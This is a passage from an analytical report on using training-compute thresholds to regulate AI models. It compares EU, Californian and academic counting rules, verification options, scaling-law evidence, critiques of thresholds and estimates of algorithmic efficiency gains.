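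Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data. Such data can train many different models, as ordinary text can, and the compute needed to generate it depends on how strictly the developer filters it. Two similar samples may have taken very different amounts of compute if one was the best of ten and the other the best of 100. These problems are real, but the recital names synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission's rule fits the Act better, though it oddly lets a developer lower its count by publishing the data.

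In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training updates strengthen the behaviour that scores well. The attempts can use far more compute than the updates. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on the result took about 10^11, roughly 540 times fewer. A rule that counted only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the search too, because its results were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them.

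The guidelines do not name such attempts, but the Commission's general rule should cover them, though it excludes the training of the separate reward models that score them. How to count reinforcement learning matters more as developers devote more compute to it. Erben and colleagues put the first stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B at about 1% of its pre-training compute, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

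In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and several students can share one teacher. The Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's count, and so do Erben and colleagues unless the two models train together. Adding all of the teacher's compute to every student's count would count the same operations many times, and nobody has a reliable way to divide it among the students. But excluding it means that a student can have a count far below 10^25 even if its teacher used 10^26.

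The two approaches differ most over models assembled from other trained models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission counts the compute behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26, while Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25. They argue that the combined model mostly reuses abilities its parts already had. They concede that developers could hide compute this way, though they had seen no evidence that anyone had. The tenfold difference between the two counts is as large as the difference between the EU's threshold and California's.

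California's rule is shorter than that and does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or merged models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it passed, describes a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A developer is covered once it has started training a model and intends to use that much compute. Under the statute, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

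### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large training run begins as work on the same model. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP therefore has to keep counting compute during later updates, in case the total crosses the threshold.

The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model if the changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

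The test uses a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The European Commission expects modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute to change a model significantly, but it presents no experiments showing that a third is a better cut-off than a quarter or a half. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold. Its *General FAQ* describes this as intentional, since most companies can then fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties.

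A model can exceed the 10^25 threshold without either of the companies that trained it having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the original developer counts only its own work, and the modifier is not a provider under the one-third test because it added only 22% of the original compute. The Commission would itself have to designate the model if it considered the model dangerous enough.

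### A model that crosses only if everything counts

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first large training run, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data and 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26. Leaving out either the synthetic data or the reinforcement learning brings the total below 10^26. The table applies each counting rule to a threshold of 10^26, although the EU's actual threshold is 10^25.

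| Counting rule | Synthetic data | Reinforcement learning | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, data kept private | Counts | Counts | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| European Commission, data published | Excluded | Counts | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, reusable data | Excluded | Counts | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| California's S.B. 53 | Not mentioned | Counts | 9 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 | Unclear |

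In California, whether the compute used to generate data counts depends on whether generating data is part of "training" a model. The developer could argue that it was preparing a dataset, and a regulator could reply that the data had no purpose other than training the model. The law's definition does not settle this, so two honest developers with identical models could reach different conclusions about whether the law covers them.

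To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if together these use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. Reinforcement learning is about 11% of their total here, so the developer might report only 8 × 10^25.

Even with an agreed rule for what to count, this model's compute would remain uncertain. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30% and documents its method and assumptions. If the provider reported 1.05 × 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.37 × 10^26. The permitted error is larger than the compute used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning combined. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the model's true compute could fall on either side of it.

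### Estimating models whose developers disclose little

Epoch AI maintains a public database of training compute. Its researchers apply the same two methods to other companies' models and fill in missing inputs from public evidence. According to Erben and colleagues, Epoch found in 2022 that the architecture and hardware estimates typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs are guessed. But agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when the same people guess the inputs for both methods.

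Estimates become much less certain when most inputs are missing, as they are for OpenAI's GPT-4. According to a press report that Erben and colleagues cite, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips. With the usual training time of two to four months and utilisation of 20% to 60%, the hardware formula gives 8 × 10^24 to 4.9 × 10^25 operations. Three months at 40% gives 2.4 × 10^25. This middle estimate is well above the EU's threshold, but the lowest is just below it. The range is sixfold even if the reported number of chips is right. Epoch can narrow such a range when there is evidence about a model's size or training time.

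When neither method is possible, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, since larger training runs tend to produce better scores. The estimate is rough because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and a single test can be misleading.

Outside estimates matter more as developers disclose less. In 2024, Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to apply both methods. A year later, Erben and colleagues found that only DeepSeek, among the developers of reasoning models they considered, had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They based part of their guidance on informal conversations with companies' employees.

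The laws in force by 2026 do little to restore public disclosure. In the EU, a provider sends its compute estimate to the Commission, to two significant figures and with a description of the method, but does not have to publish it. For California's public transparency reports, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists items including a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A reader may learn that a developer considers its model to be above 10^26, but not by how much.

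### Checking what developers report

The EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own compute figures. As of April 2026, none had an independent technical way to check them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules. It can also request documents, but these come from the developer and can all contain the same false information.

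One easy check is to compare the hardware and architecture estimates, since a developer under-reporting its compute would have to falsify both consistently. Erben and colleagues give a discrepancy of more than ten times as an example of evidence of non-compliance. That margin is far too generous for enforcing a threshold, because a developer could report 10^25 for a run of 10^26 without exceeding it. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a regulator could reasonably start asking questions at a factor of three.

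Cloud companies can provide evidence that does not come from the developer. For billing and maintenance, they already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. It also cites software that identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work.

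These records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because a customer can use the same chips for other jobs. A developer can also divide its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centres, and some cloud companies develop models themselves. Erben and colleagues report that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need other governments to cooperate or companies to volunteer their records.

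Meters inside the chips could eventually provide stronger evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and software with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make tamper-resistant meters, and widespread use would take another four years. Even if work began immediately, such meters could not verify most large training runs before the early 2030s.

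Employees may be the most likely source of information about runs that a developer does not declare. California protects some of them from retaliation for reporting violations. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the protected group as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who knows how many chips a run used may not be protected.

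### Measurement error and the factor of ten

For a developer with good records, measurement error is small compared with the tenfold difference between 10^25 and 10^26. The Commission permits an error of 30%, and the two counting methods rarely differ by more than a factor of two. A tenfold error would require a basic mistake, such as entering the wrong number of parameters.

The permitted error matters more close to a threshold. With a 30% margin, a model reported at anywhere between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 could be on either side of 10^26. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase is the same distance, this band is 27% as wide as the gap between the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. If models were spread evenly on that scale, the band would hold about a quarter as many models as the gap. A developer that wanted to avoid the law's duties would also have a reason to aim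 for the lower part of the band.

Better measurement would shrink the band, but it would not resolve disagreements about what to count. In the invented case, the choice of counting rule changes the total by less than a third, which is enough to change the model's legal status. For the ten merged models, it changes the total tenfold. A regulator needs to settle the counting rule before choosing between 10^25 and 10^26, because the same threshold can cover different models under different rules.

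## Relating training compute to dangerous capability

An accurate compute count helps a regulator only if models with higher counts tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of loose correlations from compute to prediction error, then to capability, and then to risk. This section splits capability into scores on ordinary tests and the abilities that worry regulators, because researchers have studied the test scores far more closely. The resulting chain has four links, and there is less evidence for each link than for the one before it.

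### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its *loss* measures how far off its predictions are, and it falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss to the size of a run. The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for a 2022 paper that also introduced a model called Chinchilla:

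L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, at rates that depend on the exponents α and β. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

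L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard errors are 0.03 for the first number and 0.02 for each exponent. The new fit implies that loss is lowest for a given amount of compute at about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10^25 FLOP can train a model with 289 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.91. Ten times as much compute lowers the predicted loss to 1.88, which raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token only from 14.8% to 15.3%.

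The uncertainty about the formula is larger than that change. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit to 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10^21 FLOP. The table applies each fit to the two legal thresholds, again at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Fit | Loss at 10^25 | Loss at 10^26 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.91 | 1.88 | 0.03 |
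| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.97 | 1.95 | 0.02 |

At 10^25 FLOP, the highest and lowest estimates of loss differ by 0.13, about three times the largest fall in the table. Part of this difference arises because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early. The rest is unsurprising, since 10^25 FLOP is 10,000 times larger than any run in the newest fit. But loss falls as compute increases in all three fits, and setting a threshold requires little more than that from the link between compute and loss.

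Differences in how developers spend the same compute are a larger source of scatter. For the smallest model in the European Commission's sample, with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of about 2.27. A model with the best balance of parameters and tokens could reach the same loss with about an eightieth of the compute. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from runs with far fewer tokens per parameter. Developers still have good reason to train this way because small models are cheaper to run.

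### From prediction error to test scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while a particular ability stays flat or appears suddenly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task rises to about 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a jump in the ability to do the whole task. Heim and Koessler explain many apparent jumps this way. They add that a smoother measure might help to forecast such jumps, but that finding the right one is hard.

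Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found another cause in multiple-choice tests. They gave 12 benchmarks to five families of models and measured, question by question, how closely each family's results followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the other listed answers, and it fell further when they marked each response right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

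Test scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. A larger model might give the correct answer a probability of 20%, up from 10%, but give one wrong answer 25%, up from 5%. It would then get the question wrong, even though the correct answer had become twice as likely. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale.

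*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024) and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse. Small differences in method also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, showed no steady trend in the Gadre study but improved smoothly in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details.

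The 39% result is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it appears. Lourie and colleagues tested whether trends were regular enough to extrapolate, but a threshold only has to sort models roughly by capability. Sudden jumps in scores on a task are hard to forecast, yet the models that can do the task may still be the ones trained with the most compute. Averages are also more regular than single tasks, and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* made its predictions for the average error over 17 tasks. But a regulator usually cares about a few particular abilities rather than an average. The study's largest runs also used less than 10^22 FLOP, under a thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25, so its results are weak evidence about frontier models in either direction.

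### From test scores to dangerous capability

The benchmarks in these studies mostly test reading, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model with its risk, ranks compute, benchmark scores and dangerous-capability evaluations from least to most accurate and costly. Under the proposal, high compute could move a model into a stricter tier, but low compute could never clear a model if the other measures indicated that it was dangerous.

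An established formula with a known error relates training compute to loss, but none relates it to dangerous capability. Deriving one would mean using dangerous-capability evaluations to label models as dangerous or harmless, and those labels can be wrong.

One reason is that the result depends on how hard the testers try. Developers improve a trained model with fine-tuning, tools and better instructions, and testers have to do the same, a process known as elicitation, to find out what the model can do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A tester who left them out could mistake a model trained on 10^26 FLOP for one trained on as little as 5 × 10^24, an error larger than the gap between the European and American thresholds. Heim and Koessler suggest that a regulator could set its threshold about ten times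 lower to allow for improvements still to come.

Evaluations also cover only the dangers their designers thought of. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international mechanism for pausing AI development, rejects them as the main trigger for a pause. Even for known dangers, experts may not agree on which test to use. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, cites the lack of a generally accepted biosecurity evaluation as an example of a gap in the field.

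Testers must also decide which version of a model to label. A model may fulfil a dangerous request before safety training and refuse it afterwards. If the developer publishes the parameters, the version that doesn't refuse is probably the relevant one, since users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers, the choice depends partly on how well it protects them from theft.

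### From dangerous capability to harm

A model that could help with an attack does harm only if someone uses it in a successful attack or if it causes damage unintentionally. Heim and Koessler list several factors that affect whether capability leads to harm, including how many people want to cause harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Greater capability can also reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. But people also rely on it for more important work, so its remaining mistakes matter more. Heim and Koessler say no data shows which effect is larger.

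A model's risk also depends on how widely it is used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says compute has "limited predictive power as a proxy for risk" because compute does not measure how people distribute and adopt models. A model with modest abilities can do widespread damage if millions of people use it, while a far more capable one may never be released.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

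*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between training compute and dangerous capability is too weak and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, which published a shorter version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, though most of the essay's evidence is public, so others can check it.

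Hooker's best-known evidence is that some small models beat larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored below Llama-3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B, which have between 8 and 35 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many. Hooker also tracked the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, where the average score of the best model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% over about two years. She attributes such gains to better data, better training methods and techniques such as distillation, which can raise performance without a matching increase in compute.

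These examples are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than against judging models by size, because they compare parameter counts, not compute. By the usual formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as training a 176-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens. The small models in her examples were also well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which an 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach. The comparisons show that compute alone does not determine capability, but they do not include a small model that matched the most capable models above the threshold. They are better evidence of change over time, since the small models were newer than the large ones they beat.

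Hooker's other arguments do not depend on the leaderboard. Two models can have the same compute count even if only one has had safety training. Connecting a finished model to a search engine, or giving it a long file of sensitive biological data, adds nothing to the count. Larger models also tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these harms appear far below 10^25, so neither legal threshold marks where they begin. She concludes that nobody has given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number.

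Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that an imperfect proxy can work as a first filter. A developer with fixed methods cannot cut training compute without losing capability, but it might be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark to avoid a rule. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that without some threshold, regulators would have to require costly evaluations of every new model, including thousands of harmless ones from start-ups. The article also notes that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most compute, and predicts that new dangers will appear in such models first.

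Part of the dispute is about timing. Transformer's argument concerns the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, which is likely to be large, while Hooker's examples concern the smaller models that catch up a year or two later. A threshold near the frontier could catch the first model but miss the smaller ones. Transformer acknowledges that it leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

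Later work has not settled the matter. Bommasani found a "clear lack of consensus" in 2025. Some researchers favoured well-designed compute thresholds, others opposed them, and a third group was willing to combine compute with measures closer to risk. Hooker herself would keep compute as one measure among several. *Beyond Training* (2026) still supports using compute to screen models during training, but points out that existing rules attach no duties to compute used after training. That omission has become more important because, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a little extra training can teach a model to make good use of longer reasoning, which raises its performance considerably.

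### How much correlation a filter needs

The reply to Hooker is right that a filter needs only correlation, but the correlation has to be fairly strong. Suppose compute and danger both follow bell-shaped distributions on suitable scales, and the most dangerous 5% of models deserve review. A threshold unrelated to danger that covered 10% of all models would catch 10% of the dangerous ones. The table shows what a threshold based on compute would catch.

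| Correlation between compute and danger | Dangerous models caught, covering the top 10% by compute | Dangerous models caught, covering the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 58% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 98% |

Even with the weakest correlation here, a threshold does much better than chance, but at 10% coverage it still misses most of the dangerous models. Correlation can fall quickly across a chain of links. If each of the four links from compute to harm had a correlation of 0.9, and each stage depended only on the one before, the overall correlation would be 0.9^4, or about 0.66. A threshold covering 10% of models would catch a little over half of the dangerous ones.

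Neither Hooker nor her critics estimate this correlation. Schaeffer and colleagues found high correlations among models within one family, which share much of their training method. A legal threshold compares models from different developers and years, where the correlation is probably lower. A weak correlation is another reason to cover more models and make the first check cheap.

### A study that would calibrate a threshold

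*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using capability evaluations to adjust a compute threshold over time, but does not specify which ones. A study that used evaluations this way would start with a large sample of models whose training compute is known, including many above and below each candidate threshold. The researchers would have to include obscure models as well as famous ones, or they could miss small models that are dangerous despite falling below the threshold.

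Every model would then take the same dangerous-capability evaluations, with the same tools and the same amount of expert effort. The researchers would set the pass marks in advance and use them to label each model dangerous or harmless. For each candidate threshold, they would calculate two figures:

sensitivity = dangerous models above the threshold ÷ all dangerous models

specificity = harmless models below the threshold ÷ all harmless models

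A threshold with 100% sensitivity has no false negatives, and one with 100% specificity has no false positives. Suppose a study of 100 models produced these invented results:

| | Below 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 59 | 26 | 5 | 90 |

The two thresholds would then compare as follows:

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models caught | Sensitivity | Specificity |
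|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 40 | 9 | 90% | 66% |
| 10^26 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 94% |

The lower threshold catches four additional dangerous models but also triggers 26 additional needless reviews. If each needless review costs $2 million, the additional reviews cost $52 million, so the lower threshold is worth having if missing a dangerous model costs more than $13 million. With these results, a regulator could apply the error-cost rule using evidence instead of guesses.

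Even this study would leave a wide margin of error. The lower threshold catches an extra four out of ten dangerous models, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from 12% to 74%. The researchers would also have to compare models of similar age, since newer models tend to be more capable for the same compute. They should then test the chosen threshold on models released later, because a threshold chosen to fit one sample usually performs worse on new ones.

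### Why the study is hard to do

No government appears to have published such a study. The first difficulty is finding out how much compute the models used. Companies may not disclose the exact figure or even track it, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. Outside estimates, such as the sixfold range for GPT-4, can be too rough to show which side of a threshold a model falls on. The European Commission is better placed than independent researchers because it receives the providers' own estimates.

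The tests also become less useful over time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* warns of contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data, and saturation, where scores are so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates the best models. A saturated test could still show that all the large models are dangerous, but it could not rank them. The researchers would need new tests, and would have to run them on the older models too to keep the labels comparable.

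Uneven elicitation could bias the answer. In the invented study, five of the ten dangerous models are below 10^26. Suppose the testers put most of their effort into the largest models and recognised only one of the five below 10^26. They would count six dangerous models, five of them above 10^26, and report a sensitivity of 83% for that threshold, when the true figure is 50%. The study would then seem to support a high threshold only because the testers had put too little effort into the models below it.

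For a long time there were also too few models near either threshold to test. The shortage has eased at 10^25, but many of the newer models are versions of the same few, with shared data and training methods, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

The last link, from capability to harm, is the hardest to establish. Cohere compares compute thresholds with those that doctors use for low birth weight and aviation authorities use for collision risk near airports. Researchers can check those thresholds against what happened to the babies or the aircraft. No AI catastrophe has occurred on the scale these laws are meant to prevent, so there are no such outcomes to check compute thresholds against. Experiments can partly make up for this by comparing how well people do on a safe stand-in for a dangerous task with and without a model's help. These experiments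 measure how useful the model is to an attacker, but not how many attackers there will be or how often they will succeed.

### Biological models and separate thresholds

A general threshold is least suitable for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, used about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the separate threshold of 10^23 that the 2023 executive order set for such models. That was still 17 times below the EU's general threshold and 167 times below the American one, so neither would cover a model like this if it proved dangerous.

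That does not make 10^23 the right value for biology. The clause in the order included no evidence for it, and many other biological models were within a factor of ten of it in 2024. Hooker thinks the value may have been too low, because the models above or near it did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. She cites no dangerous-capability tests for that judgement, so it is only weak evidence for a higher value. A run of 10^23 operations was also cheap. By 2024 estimates, it needed about $70,000 to $104,000 of computing, which many university laboratories could afford.

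The case for a threshold may also differ between types of biological model. Heim and Koessler distinguish specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from language models trained on large amounts of biological data, such as ESM3. They think a compute threshold could make sense for the language models, which have more varied uses, although the shortage of research on scaling affects both types.

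The order's lower threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a developer could probably avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. The general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, would then apply. Hooker names two models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that can work with biological sequences but probably would not have counted as biological models.

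Other fields have similar differences on a smaller scale. Models for writing code typically need less compute than general ones, while models that serve many languages need more, because each language takes up part of their capacity. A single threshold can therefore burden a developer for supporting more languages, even if doing so makes the model no more dangerous. Separate thresholds would treat these models more fairly, but each would need a definition of the field it covers and a calibration study based on fewer models.

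## Allowing for efficiency gains and for compute that is not counted

A calibration study would describe the models of one period. Even if a threshold separated dangerous from harmless models well when a legislature adopted it, it would gradually stop doing so as training methods improved. A developer can also make a model more capable in ways that add little or nothing to its compute count.

### Effective compute

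Researchers usually express efficiency gains as *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of the reference year, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the older methods would have needed to match it. Most papers call this gain "algorithmic", although better training data also contributes to it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives its author's own views, suggests that data may account for most of the gain.

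Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain training compute, but much harder to measure. To find the efficiency gain, a developer would have to know how an older method would have performed at a scale nobody tried at the time.

### How researchers estimate the gain

The best-known estimate of efficiency gains comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. The paper starts with the Chinchilla scaling law and multiplies the numbers of model parameters and training tokens by factors that grow every year, giving "effective" parameters and data. The fitted growth rates measure how quickly better methods reduce the parameters and tokens needed for the same performance. Effective compute is proportional to effective parameters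 times effective data, so if each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every eight and a half months.

They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: five to 14 months), an efficiency gain of roughly 3× a year (1.8× to 5.3×). The estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which the essay's author, who worked on the paper, now calls "clearly false". A later calculation with updated data kept the central figure at 3× but widened the interval to 1.5× to 64×.

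Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a broader measure. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then used a simple relationship:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes built in the same way, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

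The estimate depends almost entirely on those 12 models. The first Llama family implies a gain of 5× a year, Llama 2 implies 4×, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. With the statistical error for each family included, the estimates range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. A low k produces a high estimate because, if extra compute explains little of the improvement, better methods have to explain the rest. Ho and colleagues (2025) are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but give no firm reason to discard it.

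The highest of the main estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It measures "catch-up", the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The median slope was 16× a year, and a mean using his subjective weights was about 60×.

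The slopes behind those two figures vary widely. The full version of MIRI's post reports a gain of about 9× a year at one level, 210× at the next, and nearly 30,000× at another, where the data cover less than seven months. That last series begins with Grok 3, which xAI had trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth as much. The post's author concedes that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. When a critic objected to such outliers, the author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which lowered the weighted mean from 57× to 44× but left the median at 16×.

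Comparisons within one company are less affected by this problem. Alibaba released two Qwen models about seven and a half months apart, and the newer one scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. Although smaller, the newer model cost more to run because it generated far more tokens before answering, which offset part of the saving in training.

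### Why the estimates differ

The 3× and 60× estimates measure different things. The 3× estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, while the 60× estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training and from copying stronger models (distillation). Ho and colleagues (2025) exclude models known to be distilled, because the compute used to train the stronger model would distort the relationship they are trying to measure. MIRI's post includes them, because a company that is catching up can learn from any existing model.

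Measured efficiency gains also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how, in image recognition, the gain varies with the level of performance researchers choose. An old method could have reached an easy level with slightly more compute, so progress looks slow, but it might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so better methods seem to explain all of the improvement. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers prepared them for the benchmarks, which would make catch-up look faster than it is.

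*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of between 3× and 4× a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One is the 2024 result above, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of using models, not on the compute needed to train them. The Epoch AI essay puts the gain from all training, including post-training, at 10× a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 50×. MIRI's author expects catch-up of 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×.

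For a threshold fixed in law, catch-up is usually the more relevant rate, because a regulator who wants to know when a model below the threshold will match one above it should count gains from distillation too. But these studies measure general benchmarks, and nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for dangerous capabilities.

### How quickly a fixed value loses its meaning

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time until a capability needs ten times less compute is:

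years = 1 ÷ log10(g)

The last column of the table applies each rate for two years to a capability that at first needs 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | Source | Years until a capability needs ten times less compute | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
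| 60× | MIRI, weighted mean | 0.6 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The two lower rows are hard to believe over long periods because they rest on short stretches of data. One of the longer series in MIRI's post runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to July 2025. Its slope of 8.6× a year implies a reduction of about 150× over that time. If GPT-4 took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as the middle estimate from its reported hardware suggests, a developer could match its score in mid-2025 with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about one-sixtieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25, which GPT-4 itself probably exceeded.

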